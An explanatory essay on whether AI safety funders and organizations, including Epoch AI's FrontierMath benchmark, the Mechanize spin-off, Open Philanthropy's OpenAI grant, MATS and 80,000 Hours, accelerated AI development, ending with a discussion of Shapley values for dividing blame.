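Epoch AI collects data on the AI industry, forecasts its progress and tests what models can do. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers recording facts about AI models, such as how much computing power developers used to train them. Critics accuse it of making a mathematics test for OpenAI while many of the question writers did not know who was paying. They also blame it for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and that three Epoch staff left to start.

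It is doubtful that Epoch AI is a safety organization. Its *Making sense of AI* describes the organization as a "data-first research nonprofit" with a neutral perspective, and does not list reducing risk as a purpose. Its *Funders* states that Epoch is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good for the world, and that many of its projects may help advance AI.

Epoch's supporters had some reason to expect otherwise. In *Announcing Epoch*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, Epoch offered to help people working on AI strategy by forecasting when AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, has said that he helped start it to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting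 skewered online*, also seemed confused about what Epoch was, calling it "an artificial intelligence governance institution".

Most of Epoch's money came from people worried about AI. Open Philanthropy gave it a total of about $13.3 million before Mechanize launched in April 2025, and Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000. These donors can reasonably ask whether their money reduced the danger from AI, even if Epoch never promised that it would.

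### The FrontierMath contract

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. According to Our World in Data, many of the problems could take a specialist hours or days. A model may write and run code, and it scores a point only if its final answer is correct. The problems were new and unpublished, so that no model could have learned the answers in training. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had contributors sign nondisclosure agreements and told them not to email one another about the problems.

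According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch had not finished preparing that set when it published the statement. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

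Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to name it before the November announcement. OpenAI agreed only shortly before 20 December, when it presented its o3 model. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper, but didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them. Those facts came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong.

By then o3's score had become news. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that o3 scored slightly more than 25 per cent, when earlier models had scored less than 2. The headline quotes Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic, on how OpenAI had presented the result.

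Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing who was paying or what OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But Epoch later conceded that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch had told some of them but left many others uninformed, which the contract does not explain.

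Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's formal statement doesn't mention training. OpenAI says it did not train o3 on FrontierMath or use the data to guide o3's development. It would have had little time to do so, since Epoch seems to have started collecting problems only around September 2024. Readers on LessWrong urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, but one of the contributors did not find that very reassuring, because outsiders might be unable to check whether OpenAI had kept its word. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement.

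### How a hard test can speed up progress

Developers try many small changes to their models and keep the ones that raise test scores. A developer that has the questions and answers to a good test can check changes this way as often as it likes, while one that has to send each finished model to Epoch for scoring learns only the score. Many critics therefore cared more about OpenAI's access than about its funding. A promise not to train on the problems would not rule out using them to choose between changes, although OpenAI denies having done so for o3.

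The problems could also serve as training material. Models can learn mathematics by trial and error if a computer can check their answers, and FrontierMath was designed for automatic checking. Written solutions might also help in judging whether each step of a model's reasoning is sound. Still, a few hundred problems add little to the mathematics that a large company can already collect or pay for. One LessWrong reader estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, which OpenAI could easily have paid to somebody else. OpenAI might have had more trouble recruiting mathematicians who thought they were helping outsiders monitor AI companies.

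A benchmark can also speed up AI development through publicity. A jump in score from 2 to 25 per cent makes an impressive announcement, which may attract investors or push rivals to work faster.

The same jump can also serve as a warning, because it showed people outside OpenAI that models were getting better at advanced mathematics much faster than earlier scores had suggested. Forecasters need very hard tests to see this, because they can't tell which model is better from a test that every model passes. Two months after the dispute, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $70,000 to hold a tournament for human mathematicians, according to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*. Open Philanthropy counted the grant as part of its work on AI risk. Comparing the models with people makes their scores easier to interpret, but a high score still measures capability, not safety.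 Many supposed safety benchmarks also turned out to measure capability.

People who accept that Epoch handled the funding badly still disagree about FrontierMath itself. One participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that informing the world did more good than the acceleration did harm. He also cared less about when powerful AI arrives than about how suddenly it improves once it does, and he could not see how FrontierMath would affect that. A critic put the chance that better public understanding was worth the lost time at less than 15 per cent, and added that a warning achieves little if the organization giving it avoids talking about the danger.

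### From 5 per cent to 97.6

In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a group of 50 exceptionally difficult problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model at the time scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and afterwards solved the only problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores on it no longer distinguished the best models.

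These two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Such errors can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. If this made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved about 9 per cent of the sound ones (arithmetic), so the corrections explain very little of the rise. They matter more for high scores, since under the same assumption even a perfect model would have scored only 58 per cent on the original version.

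The rise does not show that FrontierMath accelerated anything. Models also improved quickly at programming and hacking over the same period, and Epoch's mathematics problems can hardly have caused that. A better test would compare OpenAI's scores on the problems whose solutions it had with its scores on the ones Epoch withheld. Even a large gap would be ambiguous, because a model can score higher by memorizing answers without becoming more capable.

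The evidence that the test helped safety is just as weak. Its scores publicly showed how fast models were improving, but nobody in these disputes names a decision that a score changed. Tier 4 was useful for about 14 months. Sevilla says that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read warnings about rapid AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with them. Anyone who thinks the warnings did good can count this as a benefit, but it is better evidence for the value of Epoch's research in general than for the value of the benchmark.

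Epoch has since started FrontierMath: Open Problems, a project on mathematical problems that nobody has solved, so there are no answers for a sponsor to see in advance. In 2026, OpenAI paid for work on a verifier for this project and for an audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch now lists both contracts on its website, as it promised after the dispute, but does not give the amounts.

### Mechanize

Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch in April 2025 to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents, and it started with software engineering. An agent attempts a task, such as fixing a program, other software grades the result, and training makes whatever succeeded more likely. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), citing the New York Times, reports that Besiroglu told an audience in San Francisco he wanted a fully automated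 economy "as fast as possible".

Many of Epoch's supporters were angry. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one complained that people from "a safety-focused AI org" had left to speed up AI, and thought Epoch had tacitly endorsed them by reposting their announcement with good wishes. Another asked whether an organization whose views change should return earlier donations from people who do not share its new views. He did not claim that Epoch owed refunds, and he noted that donors had received the research they paid for.

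Sevilla stayed at Epoch, but his comments added to the anger. He supported faster AI development on balance, partly because his older relatives might not live to benefit otherwise. He put the chance that AI turns out bad for humanity at 15 per cent. Some readers thought he was gambling with other people's lives for the sake of his family. Others answered that nearly everyone cares more about their own family, and that his critics were really angry because he disagreed with them about AI risk.

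Barnett defended the company by arguing that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and that nobody could predict long-term harms large enough to outweigh those benefits. He also doubted that automating programming would do much more for the economy than programming's share of office workers' wages would suggest. Critics fear that it would do far more, because AI that can program well can help build better AI.

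The founders made a different argument in their essay *The future of AI is already written*, claiming that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. Kulveit objects in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. But the founders could be right about the order and still have no reason to hurry. If Mechanize can speed up automation, other people can delay it, and the choice between speeding it up and delaying it depends on Barnett's argument about benefits and harms.

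One sceptic's argument in 2025 that there was no reason to worry, because start-ups with such grand ambitions usually fail, now looks less convincing. In August 2026 Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology, according to Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026), relaying a Business Insider report. Mechanize had raised only $9.1 million, and Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, put its staff at about 35. In September Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed him as at Google DeepMind since August.

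Unnamed people gave the $1.5 billion figure during the talks, so the final price may be different. The figure suggests that Google expected a lot of help with programming, where it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not yet known whether Google's models have improved as a result. If they improve, the most likely harm is stronger competition among the three companies.

### Is Epoch answerable for what its former staff did?

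An employer is more responsible for what its former staff do if it gave them abilities or contacts they would otherwise have lacked, if it could have foreseen how they would use them, and if they would not have done the same thing anyway.

Epoch probably taught the founders something useful. Besiroglu helped run Epoch, which, under contract to an AI company, paid experts to write hard problems that a computer could mark. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) lists benchmarks and grading systems among the things Mechanize develops. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software site GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath and later invested in Mechanize. One critic wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for using its benchmarks, but there is no evidence that Mechanize took any of them.

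Epoch's leaders must have known what these employees thought. Barnett had argued for years on the Effective Altruism Forum that its members exaggerated the danger, and he and Erdil had laughed at some of the standard arguments in a recorded debate. It is unclear whether anyone at Epoch knew about the plan for a company. Epoch had also known since its launch that its research could encourage developers. In the discussion of *Announcing Epoch*, a reader worried that Epoch's work would make people more excited about building larger models. Epoch replied that it had dropped projects or removed information at least three times to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but that big companies already had huge incentives to invest.

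Someone can know that employees are not afraid of AI without knowing that they will found a company to accelerate it. Some critics concluded that organizations with safety funding should hire only people who share their donors' values. That rule would hurt Epoch, because everyone else would find its forecasts less credible if its staff all agreed about the danger. Epoch could more easily have told donors how divided its staff were. Barnett was open about his opinions, so donors could also have asked.

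Mechanize's founders would quite possibly have started a similar company without Epoch. They believed that AI would soon be extremely valuable and that its risks were overstated, which gave them reason enough to start one. Epoch may have helped them start sooner or made them look more credible to investors. It therefore has some responsibility for Mechanize, but much less than for FrontierMath, where its own managers signed the contract and decided what to tell the contributors.

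Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has kept funding it. Coefficient gave Epoch $8.5 million in the month Mechanize launched and another $22.7 million in October 2026, a month after the reports that Google had completed its deal. Coefficient may think Epoch's research is worth the risk of another company like Mechanize, or doubt that Epoch was much to blame for Mechanize.

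## Grants and training programmes that supplied AI companies

Eight years before the dispute over Mechanize, Epoch's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, at a time when most of OpenAI's work was on making AI more capable. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the work the grant paid for. It hoped to increase safety research inside a leading lab, make the subject more respectable elsewhere, and have a voice in policy discussions if powerful AI seemed close. It also thought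 that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well. Open Philanthropy published no estimate of how much its money might speed up AI development.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged, correctly, that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organizations of their kind. Open Philanthropy also believed that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, but this was harder to know, and close friends were not the best people to judge it.

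### What the money and the board seat changed

In the discussion of *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a defender of the grant who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought OpenAI would more likely have run short of money earlier, and so moved up its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. If he is right, the grant delayed both.

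A sceptic replied that money also buys luck. He compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract big investors. The chance of at least one success in n draws is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If OpenAI could otherwise have afforded 100 draws, another $30 million would have raised its chance of success from 63 to 73 per cent. With 1,000 draws, it would have been almost certain to succeed without the grant (arithmetic). OpenAI's original donors had spoken of giving up to $1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that OpenAI could have used. The defender thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had seen investors respond to a good story and small signs of progress.

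If OpenAI did not need the money, it may have wanted something else from the grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that OpenAI gained approval as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth as much, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). The less the money mattered to OpenAI, the more the grant looks like an endorsement, so its defenders need to show that the board seat changed what OpenAI did.

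Open Philanthropy planned to hold informal reviews each year and a deeper one after three years, to check whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The defender wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns", but he named no decision that Karnofsky had changed and was not sure what he could legally make public. Karnofsky did have an opportunity to influence decisions, since he was one of only four board members whom OpenAI listed in early 2018. But OpenAI created its for-profit company during the grant's three-year term.

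### Safety donors and Anthropic

According to its own announcements, Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic 2021). The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation later renamed Polaris Ventures. Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round, which raised $580 million. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to effective altruist causes before he was convicted of fraud. Two of his colleagues also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center.

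People who worried about AI risk therefore helped fund Anthropic. Their share of the $704 million is unknown because Anthropic did not disclose how much each investor contributed. Most of them were individuals investing for a possible profit, and neither announcement names Open Philanthropy as an investor.

Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic, which is led by his wife and his brother-in-law, Amodei. These ties make it likely that Anthropic's founders knew the safety movement's arguments well, but they do not show that the movement caused the company's founding. Anthropic said its team's earlier work included GPT-3, research on how models improve with size, and learning from human preferences. The founders had done most of this work at OpenAI, so their technical skill owed little to safety nonprofits.

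Other investors might have funded Anthropic, since GPT-3 was already a year old and large language models were no longer seen as a fringe idea. But ChatGPT did not exist yet, and Anthropic expected to focus on research for the time being. It had about 40 employees when it raised the $580 million, or $14.5 million per employee. An ordinary investor might well have offered less money or asked for a product sooner, so the safety donors probably allowed Anthropic to grow faster than it otherwise would have.

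### Where MATS graduates went

MATS, a research fellowship, places about 120 fellows at a time with roughly 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. Many mentors work at AI companies, and many graduates go on to jobs there. These jobs can involve safety work, such as testing whether a model deceives people, or capability work, such as pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The published figures rarely separate the two.

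| Source | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 people, 46% of the graduates of its first four programmes | 49% in alignment or control jobs, 29% in independent alignment research, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 36 scholars, about five months later | 61% full-time in AI safety, 22% doing some safety-related work |
| MATS, notice for summer 2026 | Graduates from before 2025, number not given | 80% in AI safety or security, 10% had co-founded active safety start-ups |

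The 1.4 per cent of respondents who chose "capabilities" in the 2024 survey was one person. MATS later published a correction listing three graduates who had chosen it, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. One worked on pretraining at Anthropic and another on "alignment and pretraining" there. The third described helping start-ups that improve AI safety, which does not seem to be capability work. More than half the graduates had not answered the survey, and someone who had left safety for a better-paid job would have had little reason to answer.

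A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, does not count capability jobs in either its table or its written summary. The table covers 106 of the 123 people who chose to respond. Its entries add up to 101 people at AI safety organizations and 86 at leading AI companies, so at least 81 people must be counted in both groups. The written summary gives lower figures for safety organizations. MATS warns that successful graduates were more likely to reply.

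The most recent figure for capability jobs comes from a 2026 online discussion, in which someone at MATS said that its graduates held safety and capability jobs in a ratio of 8 to 1. He did not say how many graduates the ratio covers. The 2024 survey implied a ratio of 35 to 1. The change could mean that more graduates now build capable models, or just that MATS has become better at finding out where people went.

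He also thought that a typical new safety researcher does enough good to offset about 100 capability researchers, though he did not think 10 was a crazy figure. A much weaker assumption would be enough. With eight safety researchers for every capability researcher, MATS does more good than harm as long as one capability researcher does less than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. That margin is large, but it disappears if the safety work is itself harmful. One participant feared that research which makes today's models behave well could speed up capabilities without helping anyone control much more powerful systems. On that view, some of the eight safety researchers should be counted as adding to the harm.

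The ratio also leaves out what graduates would have done otherwise. MATS achieves a double gain when it moves a capable programmer from pretraining to safety work, but the result is a loss when someone who would have stayed in another industry now trains larger models at Anthropic. One respondent to MATS wrote that without the fellowship they would probably not have gone into technical research at all, and was less than 70 per cent sure that the change was for the better.

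### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, also steers people towards AI companies. Its job board has listed jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2024, the post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* accused OpenAI of manipulation and recklessness, and argued that effective altruist organizations should not go out of their way to give it free resources. Its author also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though less firmly, and accepted that it might make sense for some individuals to work at OpenAI.

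An earlier critic found that 80,000 Hours had listed, under AI safety, vacancies for an IT support engineer and a software engineer at OpenAI, and for a product manager at Anthropic who would build prototypes of new services. After he complained, 80,000 Hours removed one software job because it looked more like capability work than it had at first, but kept most of the others.

80,000 Hours says that it does not list capability jobs, but for a time it defended listing some jobs outside safety, arguing that readers could learn a great deal at a successful company and gain a strong credential. It later lost confidence in OpenAI and stopped listing jobs there that were only loosely connected to safety, but kept listing those in safety and information security. The case for listing the security jobs is good, because even a reckless company wants to stop thieves from taking its models, and everyone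 else is better off if it succeeds.

Product and support jobs are harder to defend. An IT engineer helps the company grow, which can help it pay for larger models, even though the engineer's own work does not make a model more capable. The usual defence is that OpenAI would have hired somebody else. That is probably true of IT support, but it also makes the benefit of taking the job small.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* now says that the impact of such work is hard to assess, that some jobs carry a risk of "doing substantial harm", and that readers should probably avoid some roles. The organization still thinks people who want to reduce AI risk should consider these companies. Its *What should you do next?* gives examples of what insiders can achieve: Jade Leung left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo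 left and co-wrote *AI 2027*. But a few selected examples don't show how many people joined for safety reasons and ended up building products.

In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped posting mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, 2026) explains that powerful AI may arrive within five years and that experienced people can do more good working on it. The post announced no change to listings at AI companies. About 88 per cent of the board's users already clicked only or mostly on AI jobs, so narrowing the board makes the choice of AI jobs matter more. The change could also do harm unrelated to AI acceleration. If an experienced manager leaves a health charity for a safety job that somebody else would have done equally well, the charity loses a manager with no benefit to AI safety.

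### Counting costs and benefits equally broadly

Coefficient's team for recruiting and training people gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS and 80,000 Hours. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal 2026) argues that even more people should do this work. Asya Bergal is on that team, so she was defending her own grants. She argues that anyone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety roughly doubles their own impact. The same reasoning applies to harm if the friend ends up doing capability work.

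Bergal cites a 2023 survey of 329 people, 60 per cent of whom named a programme or organization that her team funded among the four greatest influences on their careers. Respondents named university groups most often (25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (20 per cent). She warns that the programmes supplied the names of some respondents and that people may have answered with their funder in mind. The survey also probably missed recruits who had gone into capability research, because her team surveyed people who were already doing useful work or seemed likely to. It is decent evidence that these programmes change careers, but it can't establish how often they change them for the worse.

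A reader asked whether such programmes supply people to capability research. Another suggested that, "loosely construed", recruitment by people worried about extinction had led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the record so far was probably strongly net negative if those companies count, but he was not sure they should.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought it "pretty plausible" but not obvious that the record was net negative. He had earlier written that the movement played a substantial part in founding the three companies, a remark critics often repeat. In the 2026 exchange he added that anyone who counts the companies as harms must count benefits just as broadly. He included a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons and a community that people now consult about what to do. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration.

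The rule applies to defenders too. MATS lists Apollo Research among its results, and a graduate told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. If MATS takes credit for Apollo's research, it should also accept a share of the responsibility for any harm Apollo does, including any false reassurance from its tests and any help its former staff give AI companies through Goodfire. A narrower count can hold only graduates in capability jobs against MATS, but it must then leave Apollo out of the benefits.

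Harms and benefits may not balance even when they are counted equally broadly, because introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor and warning early about AI must each be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Bergal believes that without the movement, the world would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them, and without enough extra time to make up for it. She could be right if the companies would have appeared a few years later anyway, but her argument is much weaker if OpenAI turned a field with one cautious leader into a race.

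Bergal also expects future programmes to cause much less acceleration than early ones may have, because so much money and interest now come from people with no connection to the safety movement. Her view is consistent with the sums involved, since her team's $150 million is less than 0.1 per cent of $200 billion, the lower of the figures that Christiano's critic gave for all AI investment in 2023. But money is a poor measure of what a few unusual people can do, as the founders of Mechanize showed. The programmes' benefits may be shrinking too. One reader guessed that about half of those who take up AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, although another replied that most of the field's impact comes from informing people rather than from research.

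### Habryka's test

Habryka said he could predict fairly confidently which kinds of programme would do good and which would do harm. By his rough test, harmful programmes mostly send people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while good ones put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening and to be accurate about it. He stressed that this was only his best short summary, and that individual organizations could turn out differently from others of their kind.

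The test's main strength is that it is based on incentives instead of intentions. Nearly everyone who joined OpenAI or Anthropic for safety reasons meant well, but a donor in 2017 could not have predicted from those good intentions how OpenAI would behave once it needed billions of dollars. The donor could have noticed, however, that a lab whose main work was improving AI would reward people for improving AI. By this standard, the OpenAI grant looks bad from the start, except for Karnofsky's board seat, whose whole purpose was to counter those incentives.

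The test works less well for Epoch. Epoch's staff had good reason to publish accurate information about AI, and outsiders valued them for it. A donor using the test would probably have approved, yet Epoch still made a benchmark for OpenAI and lost three people to Mechanize. The test would have counted against Kokotajlo, who went to work at a company with the wrong incentives, but what he learned there made his later warnings more credible. If safety programmes had kept out everyone like him, fewer people could explain to the public what goes on inside AI companies.

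Habryka's suspicion of personal power is also hard to apply to government jobs. An official who can block the release of a dangerous model has more power than a writer who can only describe it, so this suspicion would count against a programme that trains such officials. But safety laws would still need people to enforce them.

MATS falls somewhere in between. A graduate who studies deception at Anthropic may have every incentive to report it accurately to colleagues, but also works for a company that profits from stronger models, and may own shares in it. Even programmes that send nobody to AI companies could soon have a similar tie if one reader of Bergal's post is right to expect much more AI safety funding to come from Anthropic's shareholders and staff. To test Habryka's predictions, programmes would have to publish each graduate's employer and type of work, follow graduates for several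 years, and try hard to find those who do not answer surveys.

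## Dividing the blame when many causes were needed

No grant, training programme or conference introduction builds a capable AI model by itself. Suppose DeepMind would never have existed if its founders, an investor or whoever introduced them at the Singularity Summit had been missing. Each of the three then has a counterfactual effect of one company, so their effects add up to three companies, even though only one was created.

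Each of the three figures is correct, but they cannot be added together. If the founders, investor and introducer had all not acted, there would have been one company fewer, so their combined effect is one company. For the same reason, critics cannot find the total harm done by the AI safety movement by adding up the counterfactual effects of its institutes, donors and conferences. Defenders who count benefits as broadly as harms have to avoid the same mistake.

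Adding up each person's counterfactual effect can also give too small a total. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, and the total is zero even though the world gained calculus.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a rule in 1953 that avoids both errors. According to Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, it became central to the theory of cooperative games, and economists and political scientists have applied it too. A contributor's **Shapley value** is the average of what they add to the result, over every order in which the contributors could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth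 to a coalition formed at random". In symbols, contributor i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, S is any group of them that does not include i, |S| is the number of members in the group, and v(S) is what the group would achieve by itself. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The first bracket is the chance that exactly this group has joined when i arrives, if all orders are equally likely. (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1.)

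In an example with invented numbers, a company has only two contributors, the founders and an introducer. The founders would succeed with probability 0.7 on their own and with certainty if the introducer helped. The introducer alone would achieve nothing.

| | Founders | Introducer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds if the founders join first | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Adds if the introducer joins first | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (the average) | 0.85 | 0.15 |
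| Counterfactual effect | 1 | 0.3 |

The counterfactual effects add up to 1.3 companies and the Shapley values to one. If the founders alone would have succeeded with probability p, the introducer's Shapley value is (1 − p)/2. That is 0.5 if they had no chance without help, and 0.025 if they had a 95 per cent chance. The value of p has to be estimated separately, and most of the argument about DeepMind is about that estimate. Mallaby's remark that Hassabis had "no plan B" suggests a low number, while the year Hassabis spent preparing to approach Thiel suggests a higher one.

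Supporters of the Shapley value point out that it is the only rule that meets four conditions that seem fair, which Sempere lists. The shares should add up to the total, equal contributors should get equal shares, and anyone who adds nothing to any group should get nothing. If a project has two separate parts, a contributor's share of the whole should be the sum of their shares in the parts.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) derives the same rule for dividing blame from three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, renaming people must change nothing, and a person must get more blame in one situation than in another if they add more to the blame of every group in it. But applying the rule requires a figure for how blameworthy each group is, so it does not help people who disagree about whether an AI company did harm.

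### Should donors use it?

Sempere wants people who judge charitable work to use Shapley values, because judging by counterfactual effects can lead well-meaning people to a worse result. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they could pay for a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each could pay for a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If both choose the joint project, each can claim a counterfactual effect of 15, which looks better than 10, but the total good done is 15 units instead of 20. Each person's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so Shapley values favour the separate projects.

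He also thinks that counterfactual effects make charity look too cheap. Saving a life may require a donor with $5,000, a charity to do the work, an evaluator to recommend the charity and a writer to make the idea popular. If all four are necessary, the donor's counterfactual effect is one life but the donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, which makes the cost per life saved $20,000. That is the true cost if the other three also spent $5,000 each. But an honest charity that switched to Shapley values on its own would look worse than its competitors.

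People on both sides say the question is settled. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" where people cooperate. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) says it is "settled" that anyone deciding what to do should consider only the difference their action makes.

The case for judging an action only by the difference it makes comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hundred people will die unless four rescuers go to them together, and one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. If the four share credit equally, that rescuer gets credit for 25 lives by joining the others and 50 by going alone. Equal sharing therefore favors going alone, even though fifty more people would die.

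Parfit's example defeats equal division but not the Shapley value. Sempere (2020) points out in *Shapley Values II* that the Shapley value also takes account of what the rescuer could do alone. Applying his method gives the rescuer a value of 62.5 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, so the rule correctly favors joining.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a harder case, which Sempere quotes. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or pay for her own project and produce 10. Her simple Shapley values are still 7.5 and 10, so choosing the project with the higher value would lead her to the worse one. Ord suggested treating Bob's payment as fixed. If Alice also gets credit for what she could do alone, her values become 12.5 for the joint project and 10 for the solo one (own calculation), so the better project now has the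 higher value.

With these repairs, the Shapley value adds little to a plain counterfactual comparison. In both examples, the choice affects only what everybody achieves in total, and the chooser's Shapley value rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in that total. Both methods therefore favour the option with the higher total.

The counterfactual method also works for Alice and Bob before either has paid. If Bob would drop the joint project when Alice did, her leaving would lead to 20 units instead of 15, so she should leave. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that every apparent counterexample disappears once people work out what the others would do.

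Sempere has a good reply to Ord: people who take other people's commitments as fixed are easy to manipulate. Bob could pay early for a charity he loves, knowing that Alice would then have to support it too. Safety researchers are in Alice's position when an AI company announces that it will build a powerful model whatever they do. If they believe the announcement, helping make the model safer will usually look better than refusing, so every company has a reason to make one. Researchers should ask whether the company would really go ahead without them, and whether helping this time will encourage the next company to say the same.

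A reader of the 2026 essay suggested that the two sides were answering different questions, one about how to share credit fairly and the other about how to choose an action. That seems right. A donor choosing the next grant needs to know the grant's counterfactual effect, including its effect on how other people behave. Someone dividing the blame for OpenAI's founding needs shares that add up to the total, and could reasonably use Shapley values if there is an agreed list of people to divide it among.

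### Who belongs on the list

In Sempere's follow-up, the researcher Ozzie Gooen imagines that Emma sees 50 puppies drowning and can save only 30 by herself, so she calls Phil and they save all 50. The Shapley values are 40 puppies for Emma and 10 for Phil. But Emma would not exist without her parents, and her parents would not exist without theirs. If everyone who was necessary gets a share, Emma's and Phil's shares become infinitesimal. In another of Gooen's puzzles, Emma notices the puppies only because a rock splashes into the pond, and Gooen asks what the rock's share is.

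*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* makes the same complaint with the example of paying $100 to have life-saving medicine delivered. The payer has to share the credit if a person delivers the medicine but keeps all of it if a robot does, although the patient is equally well off. Nobody would blame the chessboard that gave Hassabis something to talk to Thiel about, even if the conversation would have failed without it. It is sensible to leave out the chessboard because it cannot choose, but that reason comes from a view about responsibility, not from the formula.

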